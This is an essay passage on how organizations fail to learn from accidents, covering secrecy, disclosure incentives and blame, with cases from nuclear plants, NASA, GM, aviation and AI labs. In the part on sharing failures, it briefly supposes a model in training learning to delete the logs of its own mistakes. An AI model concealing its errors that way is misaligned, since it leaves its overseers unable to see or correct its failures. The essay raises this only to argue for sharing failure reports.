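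The drafts seem closer to what the NRC did. One of its officials had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, and the TVA engineer's analysis had also reached the agency. The NRC passed neither warning on to the power companies. Denton was in effect predicting that his office would have acted on Dunn's warning after failing to act on two others, although Dunn's was perhaps the plainest of the three.

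A warning that reached the plant would still have had one more organization to get through. The plant belonged to a group of companies, one of which had final responsibility for the design while another, Metropolitan Edison, ran the plant. The commission found that reports of events at other plants went first to technical analysts who had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to screen them. The analysts sometimes took several months to route a summary to the right person, and it might then wait several more months for someone in the training department to read it. Operators got one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. A bulletin from B&W about the pumps would presumably have moved faster than an ordinary summary, but if each stage had taken four months, the delays would have used up most of the year that Denton was counting on.

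Metropolitan Edison was also slow to learn from its own plant. The relief valve had stuck open there a year before the accident. The company responded by installing the misleading light, which made matters worse because it showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. In November 1978 a mechanic shut down the entire plant by tripping a switch he thought would turn on a light. The only correction was a guard over that switch. Argyris would have called both fixes single-loop learning.

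Relief valves had stuck open at B&W's plants nine times before the accident. A power company with one or two B&W reactors might have seen this once or never, and could have taken it for bad luck. Only B&W could have seen the pattern, because it knew of all nine cases, but it didn't tell its customers. After 1979, the American nuclear industry set up a body to deal with this kind of failure between firms. But the delay inside B&W came first, since the company couldn't send a warning until it had agreed internally on what the warning meant.

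### What Vaughan means by structural secrecy

The Three Mile Island case fits the simplest idea of structural secrecy, in which a message fails to arrive. Diane Vaughan developed the term for a harder case. In the years before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up, the facts about its damaged O-rings circulated fairly well inside NASA. Vaughan's *System Effects* says that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and their history, and it rejects the usual suspicion that managers hid bad news from their superiors. The same was true of the insulating foam that came off the Shuttle's fuel tank and fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. But people at the top could find out how serious these problems were only by asking the engineers and managers who had already judged them acceptable.

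They reached that judgment through a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, in which each decision to accept some damage became the precedent for the next. The safety margin for the O-rings that Feynman criticized was part of this process, and engineers calculated one for the foam too. The evidence was also confusing. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which made it look as though a repair had worked. Some incidents happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected them again, and others were so frequent that they came to seem normal.

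NASA checked such judgments before every launch in a four-tier review of the engineers' risk assessment. The review was adversarial by design and open to all. But each tier depended on the project teams for its information, so the review mostly tested whether their analysis had been done properly. For years it approved flights with both problems.

A little arithmetic shows why extra tiers don't help much with this. Suppose that each tier misses a fraction $m$ of the errors it could in principle see, and that a fraction $s$ of all errors lies in the evidence that every tier takes from the same team. After $k$ tiers, the share of errors still undetected is

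$$s + (1-s)\,m^k.$$

If no errors were of the shared kind and each tier missed half, four tiers would let through only 6%. With $s = 0.4$, four tiers let through 44%, and eight still let through 40%. The numbers are invented, but for any $s$ the share of errors let through cannot fall below $s$, however many people sign the form. To do better, a reviewer has to get evidence from somewhere else, for example by testing an O-ring in the cold.

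According to Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures*, NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and had no means to run their own tests. Their numbers had also fallen as NASA handed more of the oversight to contractors. An outside panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals. The safety staff heard about a problem only if the engineers called it serious.

The night before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places discussed by telephone whether the O-rings would seal in the cold. Nobody told the safety staff that the call was taking place. Engineers at the contractor recommended a delay, and managers answered by asking them to prove that it was unsafe to fly. Normally engineers had to prove that it was safe. Since no Shuttle had flown in such cold, they had no figures that could have proved it. Other people on the call had relevant information but did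 not feel entitled to speak, because of their rank, location or specialty. (Fear of speaking up is a barrier of its own, and it was present here too.)

With Columbia, NASA had 16 days instead of one evening. Cameras had recorded the foam hitting the wing, and the film circulated widely inside the agency. Engineers wanted satellite pictures of the damage, but managers blocked the request because it had not come through the proper channels. This time safety staff attended the management meetings, but they raised no objection. According to Vaughan, they stayed silent because they had no independent information and little authority.

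After Challenger, NASA tried to correct these faults. The presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with its own money and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. Each space center kept a safety organization that reported to the center's director and got its funds from the activities it was supposed to oversee. Other changes were better, such as allowing engineers into all levels of the launch review. Several of the managers involved moved to other posts or retired early, which would have made sense as a remedy if they had been hiding information. Budget cuts and the schedule for the International Space Station later undid some of the progress.

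The board that investigated Columbia came to much the same view as Vaughan, but its agreement is hardly independent support, because she worked on its staff and wrote most of the relevant chapter of its report. Her definition of secrecy is also so broad that it could apply to almost any large organization that misjudged a risk, and "secrecy" is an odd word for what went wrong if everybody knew about the foam. The two histories also differ. Worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but Vaughan and the board found no such trail for the foam. NASA had expected some damage to the Shuttle's tiles from the start and budgeted for it as maintenance. For most of Columbia's history, then, there was no dissenting opinion that could have been lost in the organization's structure.

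Still, unlike a story of reckless managers, the account explains why NASA grounded the Shuttle to fix other faults, including a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. NASA's structure relayed dangers that were obvious to the engineers who found them, but it was bad at relaying ambiguous ones, on which a second opinion would have been most useful.

### A fix that the records did not show

In General Motors' ignition switch case, the missing information was about a repair. The company sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with a switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or the driver's knee could knock it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. General Motors began to recall the cars only in 2014, more than ten years after engineers first noticed trouble with the switch. Its board then hired the lawyer Anton Valukas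 to find out why.

Valukas reported that many of the company's engineers treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, partly because they did not realize that the airbags lost power along with the engine. The people who knew about switches worked on a different part of the car from those who knew about airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to the airbag failure in 2007 after investigating a fatal crash, and the company had his report in its files.

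In April 2006 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved a change to a small internal part that made the switch harder to turn, but he kept the old part number. Manufacturers use part numbers to tell versions of a component apart, so anyone who looked up the switch afterward would conclude that old and new Cobalts had the same one.

Investigators inside the company later noticed that the airbag failures occurred in Cobalts up to model year 2007 and not in later ones. When failures stop at a certain date, the cause is probably something that changed at about that time. The improved switch was such a change, but it did not appear in the records, and DeGiorgio told the investigators that the switch had not changed, so they looked elsewhere. In 2013 an engineer working for the parents of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took old and new switches apart and found the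 difference.

DeGiorgio told Valukas that he did not remember approving the change. If he concealed it, the problem began with one person's secrecy rather than the company's structure. But one engineer's answer could mislead the company for years only because its investigators had no record of the change to check it against. They could have bought two switches and taken them apart to compare, but nothing in the part number suggested a change. An incomplete record can mislead investigators more than a missing one, because an investigator who finds no record will usually examine the part.

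### The case for compartments

Given these cases, it might seem best to let everybody see everything. Organizations restrict information because some of it is worth stealing, and the risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. If each person independently has a probability $q$ of leaking a secret in a given year, through malice, carelessness or a stolen password, the chance that at least one of $N$ people leaks it is

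$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, a secret has about a 5% chance of leaking in a year when 50 people know it and a 63% chance when 1,000 do. The real figures are unknown and people's risks are not independent, but cutting the number of people with access is one of the few measures that works against both spies and careless employees.

AI companies have reason to worry about both. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he secretly worked with Chinese firms. The weights of a trained model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are even more valuable, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

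The companies responded by restricting what their own staff could see and do. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* described "information tenting" at OpenAI, where employees could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared for it. While developing the o1 model, team members had to check that a colleague was inside the "tent" before discussing the model in shared office space. The newspaper relied partly on people close to the company, so these details are less certain than those of a published policy. Anthropic published its own measures in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. It required two people to authorize access to the model's weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

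Of these two policies, the tent poses the greater risk to learning because it restricts conversation, and much of what an organization learns about its failures first comes up in conversation. Anthropic's limits do little to hinder learning, since an engineer can report, analyze and fix a failure without copying the weights.

### Sharing failures without sharing designs

A company could try to restrict access to its designs while sharing information about its failures freely. In several of the cases above, this would have been easy. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to know that the pressurizer could look full while the core was running dry, and that they should leave the emergency pumps on. This information would not have shown a competitor how to build a reactor. General Motors' investigators needed the redesigned ignition switch to have a new part number.

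Oak Ridge was a harder case because some of the safety information was itself secret. Los Alamos could have sent a list of maximum quantities with no explanation, but the staff would have had to apply it to every new tank and pipe without knowing why the limits existed. Feynman instead explained the role of neutrons, so the plant's engineers could work out the dangerous cases themselves, and he did not have to tell them how to build a bomb to do this.

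AI developers will often be in Oak Ridge's position. Suppose that a model in training learns to delete the logs of its own mistakes. If other teams in the company are told what the model did, they can search their own logs for gaps. But to find out whether their own model is likely to learn the same behavior, they also need to know what in the training rewarded it, and the training method may be the information that the company is keeping secret from them.

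Someone also has to recognize that a failure matters to another team. When projects are closed to each other, the team that had the failure does not know what the others are building, and the others do not know to ask. Ten closed projects make 45 pairs of teams that might need to warn each other. A small safety group with access to all ten could replace these with ten connections, while adding few people who might leak secrets. NASA's experience suggests that such a group needs its own budget and the ability to run its own tests, or it will end up repeating what the project teams have told it.

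Failure reports can also leak. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging the year before and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. A widely read collection of accidents would attract the same kind of attention, and for an AI system it might double as a list of ways to make the system misbehave. That is a good reason to keep a working exploit or a training recipe out of the version everyone reads, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that something went wrong, what the system did, and whom to ask about it. A need-to-know rule requires employees to justify each disclosure. The company could instead send these basic facts to every team unless somebody gives a written reason to hold them back.

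## Secrecy between firms and learning from others' accidents

Even a company whose departments share information freely may share none with other companies. Five companies with similar plants have about five times as much experience together as any one of them has alone, but each can learn only from its own if they keep it secret from one another.

### Why firms keep accidents to themselves

Organizations withhold accident information to protect state security or trade secrets, avoid liability, or preserve their reputation. A navy may fear that an account of a submarine fire will reveal to an enemy how the boat works. A chemical company may have to disclose its recipe to explain why a reaction ran away. A car maker's candid memo about a brake can become the strongest evidence against it in a lawsuit. Almost all organizations care about their reputation, and ESReDA includes reluctance to discuss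 embarrassing problems in public among the reasons why companies learn so little from each other.

Different motives for secrecy call for different remedies. A chemical company can usually remove a secret recipe from its report and still warn others that the cooling failed. A car maker facing a lawsuit has a harder problem, because other car makers need to hear it admit that something went wrong, but that admission also helps the plaintiff. Leaving out the company's name protects its reputation to some extent, although in an industry of six companies the others will guess which one it was. State security is probably the worst case, since a government may treat even the fact that an accident happened as secret.

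### What a disclosure costs, and who gains

Suppose that five firms run the same kind of plant and each has one accident a year. Telling the others about an accident costs a firm $6 million in legal expenses, lost orders and staff time, and the information is worth $3 million to each of the other four. Each disclosure is therefore worth $12 million to the other firms, and the group gains $6 million overall.

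A firm that discloses loses 6 and receives none of the 12. If the other four keep quiet, it ends the year at −6 if it discloses and at 0 if it doesn't. If the other four all disclose, it ends at 12 − 6 = 6 if it discloses and at 12 if it doesn't. Either way, it does better by 6 if it keeps quiet. All five therefore keep quiet and end up with 0, although each could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when nobody is callous, because a manager who wants the whole industry to be safer still faces the same figures.

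The firms can change the choice by forming a pool that is closed to those who don't share. A firm then receives the other members' reports only if it contributes its own, so membership in a pool of $n$ firms is worth

$$3(n-1) - 6.$$

| Firms in the pool | Value of reports received | Cost of own report | Net value to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
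| 5 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Once four firms are in the pool, the fifth gains 6 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. But two firms that start a pool lose 3 each, and three only break even, so each firm would like the others to go first. An industry can therefore go without a pool for decades, until something brings most of the firms in at the same time.

A pool can also fail after it has started, because a member may hide its accident, save the 6 and still receive the 12. Suppose the pool discovers a hidden accident with probability $p$ and then expels the firm for $T$ years, each of which would have been worth 6 to it. Hiding the accident saves the firm 6 now and costs it $6Tp$ on average, so the firm does better by reporting only if $p > 1/T$. With a ten-year expulsion, the pool has to discover more than one hidden accident in ten. This calculation treats future money as worth the same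 as money now, so it understates the discovery rate the pool needs. Explosions are easy to discover, but near misses are much harder. The other members may also hesitate to expel a firm, since each would lose its reports, worth 3 a year.

Unequal exposure causes a different problem, because the firm with the most lessons to share has the strongest reason to stay out. If one of the five firms has three accidents a year while the others have one each, it loses 18 by sharing its lessons and gains 12 from theirs, so it leaves. The group then loses three of its seven lessons, and the value of membership to each remaining firm falls from 12 to 3.

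The pool could retain this accident-prone firm if members can keep their reports away from courts and newspapers. If that cuts the cost of each disclosure from 6 to 3, the firm pays a total of 9 for a benefit of 12, so it stays.

### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, bad weather diverted Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 from Washington National Airport to Dulles. A controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 when it was 44 miles out, without mentioning an altitude. The captain took this to mean that the crew could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but only in its map view. The side view began six miles from the airport, where it gave 1,800 feet. The captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum on the way down, discussed it with the crew, and decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia,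 about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board. *Boeing 727-231*, a case history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes this sequence.

Six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had made the same descent on the same approach and landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash (NTSB 2022 in the online edition) does not name the airline. The FAA identifies it as United, as does *From There to Here, With Your Support* (NASA ASRS 1996), a newsletter of the confidential reporting system that US aviation set up after the crash.

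United knew about the incident because it had just started a program that let pilots report safety problems without giving their names or risking punishment. The captain explained that he had looked at the side view of the chart, seen 1,800 feet, and overlooked the higher minimum. United then showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA or change its own procedures. It did send its crews a notice reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

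The test with the other pilots was weak evidence that the chart was safe, as any short run of successes would be. Those pilots also had an easier task, because they were not flying an aircraft through cloud while they looked at the chart.

United did contact the FAA's control tower at Dulles, although short accounts usually say it kept the warning to itself. According to the NTSB, United's representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport, and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. The FAA also describes this contact, but writes that the incident was not reported outside United, while NASA ASRS says the FAA was notified. These accounts are consistent if telling one tower does not count as telling the agency. The tower was a local office and could not redraw the chart or warn other airlines.

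Even the local arrangement would have been enough to prevent the crash if it had been applied. On December 1 the controller gave the clearance when Flight 514 was 44 miles out, and the plane descended 5,200 feet over about 19 miles before it hit the mountain. If the controller had waited until the plane was 30 miles out, the crew could have made the same mistake and lost only about 1,400 of their 7,000 feet by that point.

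TWA also knew about the general danger. In July 1970 it had written to the FAA that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous, and the US Air Force had raised a similar question in 1967. In December 1970 the FAA warned its controllers in an internal notice, which it canceled six months later. United could have added the specific airport and chart, and the fact that a competent captain had just misread it. The FAA now thinks that wider distribution might have prevented the crash. Its caution seems right, because the TWA crew had not planned to land at Dulles and would have had to remember a bulletin. But the captain did hesitate over the 3,400 feet, and remembering the United incident would have been useful to him then. Earlier that morning another airline's pilot, cleared for the same approach without an altitude, had asked the controller for one and accepted a radar-guided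 landing instead.

None of the usual motives for secrecy explains United's conduct very well. It had promised to protect its pilots' identities, which may have made it cautious, but it could have left out their names. It had no obvious commercial reason to withhold a warning that might have kept a competitor's plane from hitting a mountain. According to NASA ASRS, there was no generally accepted way to get such a warning to the whole aviation community quickly. In the terms of the game, disclosure would have done United little harm, but it would have brought no benefit either, and it would have taken some effort.

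### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

Two warning signs appeared in Soviet RBMK reactors before one exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. An RBMK uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it turns to steam, the chain reaction can speed up and make more steam. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. The feedback from steam is stronger when fewer rods are in the core.

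The accident at Leningrad in 1975 damaged the first reactor of the type used at Chernobyl. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised the group's original account of the disaster in light of later Soviet reports. The group concluded that the Leningrad accident had already indicated major weaknesses in the design, and that the staff at Chernobyl did not know its nature and causes. It attributed this to a lack of communication between the organizations that operated the plants. The group does not say whether anyone ordered the information withheld, though state secrecy is an obvious possible explanation.

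The other warning came in late 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled the rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorber could slow it down. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in completely. Later calculations showed that, in a core with the equivalent of only seven rods left in it, the shutdown system added to the reaction for the first eight of those seconds.

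This time, the reactor's chief design engineer did tell the other RBMK plants about the effect. He also promised design changes and proposed a limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods. He did not make the changes, and the limit never came into force. A Soviet commission later found that the limit would still have allowed dangerous rod positions. The IAEA group attributes the inaction to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

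On April 26, 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 ran a test at low power with nearly all the control rods out and then shut the reactor down. Nobody knows for certain what started the power surge, but the group thinks the entry of the rods probably contributed decisively.

Poor communication between operators can explain why Chernobyl's staff knew so little about the accident at Leningrad, but not why the fault in the control rods wasn't fixed. The designers knew about the fault, the plants had been told about it, and specialists had measured it in the reactor that later exploded. Yet the operating procedures used by the people on shift did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on how many rods were still in the core.

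### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies have shared accident information frankly for decades, which is the best reason to doubt that firms will always hide their failures from each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. In *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, Blandford and May describe INPO and its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, as private organizations with important functions in the industry. The fullest study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994).

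INPO collects reports of events from its members, picks out the significant ones and sends them to all plants with recommendations. Every couple of years, a team that includes staff from other plants visits each site. The visitors watch the operators work, check whether the plant has acted on earlier recommendations, and write a blunt evaluation for its management. INPO does not publish these evaluations. Rees argues that this is why they are blunt, and why plant staff talk openly to the visitors.

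The other half of the explanation gives his book its title. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company's future depended on the worst operator in the country. This changes the payoffs in the disclosure game. Suppose a warning makes four other firms safer and saves its sender a loss of 2 for each. The sender gives up 6 but saves 8, so it will disclose even without a pool. The accident also led all the companies to join at the same time, so none had to go first.

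INPO can pressure companies that don't improve. Chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The hardest case Rees describes is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president took the matter to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

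Critics of the arrangement can also cite Peach Bottom. People who lived near the plant could not read the evaluations, and the managers who did read them had failed to act. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the visiting evaluators are too lenient with colleagues who will later inspect them. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain reports that INPO had given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

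Defenders reply that plant staff would say less if they expected their words to appear in a newspaper or in court, so published evaluations would contain little. The confidentiality is also limited. Companies still have to report significant events to the NRC, which publishes the reports, and the NRC has its own inspectors at the plants. NRC staff can also read INPO's evaluations, even though the public can't.

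The reply is persuasive for a country with a regulator as strong as the NRC, and Rees thought that INPO's authority depended partly on the NRC's backing. Without such a regulator, outsiders would have only the members' word that they were behaving well. Yet in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose stuck valve had gone unheeded before Three Mile Island, discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Years of peer visits and NRC inspections had not prevented the damage, so the case is not evidence for openness either.

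Other industries may find INPO difficult to copy. American power companies in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own territories and hardly competed, so they did not lose customers to rivals by reporting honestly. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but recognized that oil companies compete more and have more technology to protect, which is also true of AI developers.

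### Lessons that arrive and do not take hold

A plant can receive a new rule after an accident elsewhere without learning the reason for it. After the Leningrad accident, the regulations for RBMK reactors set a new limit on withdrawing control rods. If the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods was left in the core, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff there thought the limit was meant to control how power was distributed within the core.

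Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident and had every reason to show that nobody had explained the rule. But the IAEA group also found that operators commonly understood the limit this way and seemed unaware of its effect on the feedback from steam. The control room had no direct display of the figure, and the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. On the day before the explosion, the staff ran the reactor below the limit for more than six hours. A skilled operator may believe that he can keep the power balanced with fewer rods than the rule requires, but he would be less likely to try it if he knew that the reactor's shutdown system depended on the rule.

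Accident reports can have the opposite fault and describe the event so specifically that readers elsewhere don't see how it applies to them. Wilkinson and Rycraft reviewed research for Magnox, an operator of British nuclear sites. They note in *Improving organisational learning* that people remember things in concrete form, which makes it hard to generalize from them. A memory of a stuck valve, for example, helps mainly with other valves. Several examples from different fields make it easier to see what they have in common.

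They also criticize the way companies pass lessons on. Most do it passively, with bulletins and summaries, although studies of safety training find that discussion and practice work better when the hazards are serious. The receiving end often has too few people to do anything with what arrives. The nuclear industry has a more mature system than most, and even there the same events recur. (The 80-page study behind their paper is not available outside the nuclear industry.)

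Some readers understand the lesson of an accident but decide that it applies to somebody else. ESReDA gives "that couldn't happen to us" as a typical reaction to an accident at another company. The IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including those about operator training and learning from operating experience. At Fukushima in 2011, hydrogen from overheated fuel exploded in the reactor buildings. According to ESReDA, most American and European plants had been equipped for years with units that turn hydrogen into water before it can explode, but neither Fukushima's owner nor the Japanese regulator had followed their example.

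People who dismiss reports from elsewhere are often right, which makes the habit hard to break. If a plant receives 500 such reports a year and only ten apply to it, an engineer who dismisses them all will be right 98% of the time but will miss the ten that matter.

It helps to consider the parts of an accident separately when deciding whether its lessons apply elsewhere. Blandford and May insist on separating reactor technology from plant operations, because different organizations are responsible for them. After Chernobyl, an American operator could fairly say that its reactors had no graphite-tipped control rods, but not that its crews would never change a test procedure on the spot because the original conditions had become hard to reach, as the staff of Unit 4 did.

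ESReDA advises investigators to notice when people say an accident could not happen to them but don't explain why. Investigators can check an explanation. If an engineer claims that hydrogen could never build up in her plant because it has equipment to remove it, they can see whether the equipment is there and works without electricity.

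## Blame and the failure to report

United Airlines learned of a captain's misreading of the Dulles chart because he reported it under a program that promised not to punish him. In most of the other cases so far, somebody also wrote the problem down, and the difficulty was getting the warning to the right people. Many events are never reported because the only person who knows about them has a good reason to keep quiet.

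The argument that blame leads to silence has three premises. The people who know most about an event are often those who could be punished for it. They report it only if they expect silence to harm them more. Most events leave no trace, so a person who keeps quiet will probably not be found out. If all this is true, an organization that punishes mistakes will learn of very few of them.

### When a report is worth making

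On this argument, a person reports their own mistake if

$$c + R - b < dS.$$

Here $c$ is the time and effort of making the report, $R$ is the penalty the person expects after admitting the mistake, and $b$ is what they gain from reporting, such as seeing the hazard removed. The variable $d$ is the chance that someone discovers the mistake anyway, and $S$ is the penalty for having kept quiet.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a double dose and the patient comes to no harm. In this example, with invented figures, she values the time and trouble of filling in the form at half a day's pay, and the chance that her report leads to a fix at the same amount. She expects to lose four days' pay if she reports the error, and 20 if someone finds out that she hid it, which has a 5% chance of happening. Her expected loss is 0.5 + 4 − 0.5 = 4 days' pay if she reports the error and 0.05 × 20 = 1 if she doesn't,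 so she keeps quiet.

The hospital could persuade her to report by discovering more than 20% of hidden errors, or by fining people more than 80 days' pay for hiding a harmless one. Both would be difficult, and it would be much easier to cut the penalty for a reported error to less than one day's pay. Doubling all the penalties would make matters worse, because reporting would then cost her 8 days' pay, compared with an average of 2 for staying silent.

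Protection may still not be enough. If the hospital cuts the expected penalty for a reported error to 0.8 days' pay, the nurse will report it, unless she believes that nobody reads the forms. In that case $b$ falls to zero, reporting costs her 1.3 days' pay, and she will not report the error. ESReDA lists several causes of under-reporting, including a reporting system that staff see as a "black hole", lack of time, and uncertainty about which events count. The psychologist James Reason gives a similar list in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997), but puts lack of trust above the rest.

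Nobody works out these numbers before deciding whether to report, and many conscientious people report even when it harms them. But people do have some idea of what happened to the last colleague who admitted a mistake. Reason quotes two specialists who warn that disciplining even one person after a report could stop useful reports from coming in.

### Why report counts mislead

Suppose one ward makes 100 medication errors a year and reports 10% of them, while another makes 50 and reports 60%. The hospital's safety office receives 10 reports from the first ward and 30 from the second, so it will probably praise the first and send its trainers to the second. If a new manager later halved the first ward's errors and raised its reporting rate to 60%, its reports would triple, and the manager might have to explain the increase.

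Real report counts are just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, a safety body for charter and business aviation, runs a program in which flight crews and other staff report problems. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. The foundation said possible reasons included better safety, the end of the winter weather, and lower participation. AIN leaned toward lower participation, since other programs were still receiving plenty of reports. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the year's decline encouraging, but the foundation promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue." Its *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) acknowledged that the data could point to where the risks were but could not measure how much they had changed.

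Managers make the counts even less reliable when they reward low ones. ESReDA warns against bonuses for a low accident rate and campaigns for "1000 days without an accident." It also cites evidence that the airlines with the fewest minor incidents are the most likely to have a major accident. ESReDA attributes this to crews losing the ability to cope with problems because they rarely encounter them. But under-reporting could produce the same pattern if the incident counts come from voluntary reports.

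An organization can estimate how many events go unreported by comparing its reports with an independent count. British Airways scanned its aircraft's flight data recorders for unusual events, and Reason describes how it kept the crews' names from management. If the recorders show 50 events of one kind and pilots reported 30 of them, the reporting rate for that kind is about 60%. The rate may be lower for events that recorders can't detect, because pilots have more reason to report what the company will find out anyway.

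### Edmondson's hospital study

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, came across this problem unexpectedly while studying whether better teamwork on hospital wards goes with fewer drug errors. She reported the results in a 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which Psych Safety summarizes under the same title. The paper opens with a patient recovering from heart surgery who was getting lidocaine, a drug for irregular heartbeat, instead of the blood thinner heparin. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the error.

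The study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

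Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but their detected error rates were higher. The detected error rate correlated at 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached the staff, and at 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed. Her explanation was that the good units were more willing to report errors, not that they made more of them.

Two further results support Edmondson. Adverse drug events that involved no human error were unrelated to how people rated their unit, so the highly rated units probably did not simply have more drug problems of every kind. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson said that the climate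 varied between wards of the same hospital and depended a lot on particular doctors and nurse managers. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The study covered only eight units, and by a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.74 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.95. The survey's most direct measure, willingness to report, had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors revealed only by staff reports and 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. Edmondson's explanation predicts this gap, but with eight units chance could easily produce it. She also wrote that the study could not separate actual errors from detected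 ones.

Later researchers call what she found psychological safety, a group's shared belief that its members can speak up without ridicule or punishment. Infection Control Today describes a larger study, in which Hannes Leroy and colleagues surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looked at error reporting six months later. Teams with more psychological safety reported more errors, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. This fits the idea that openness raises the number of reported errors and care lowers it. A conference paper, *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses*, also found that psychological safety and the nurse manager's behavior influence whether nurses report errors. Studies with larger samples therefore support the link with reporting, but they did not count unreported errors, so they can't show that open teams make fewer errors.

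### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known attempt to make reporting less risky is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which started in April 1976 in response to the crash of TWA Flight 514. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA handed the system over because it realized people would not trust one run by the agency that punishes them.

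Anyone can report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The form takes about half an hour and has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts first check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the name still attached. Otherwise they can call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a wrong chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, but it cannot make them act.

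NASA did not make the reports anonymous from the start. Reason argues against anonymous reporting because analysts can't ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, managers may dismiss the report as the work of a troublemaker, and in a small company everyone will guess who wrote it.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the reporter gets in return. The FAA will not use the report as evidence. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still find the person at fault, but it will impose no fine or license suspension provided that:

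- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

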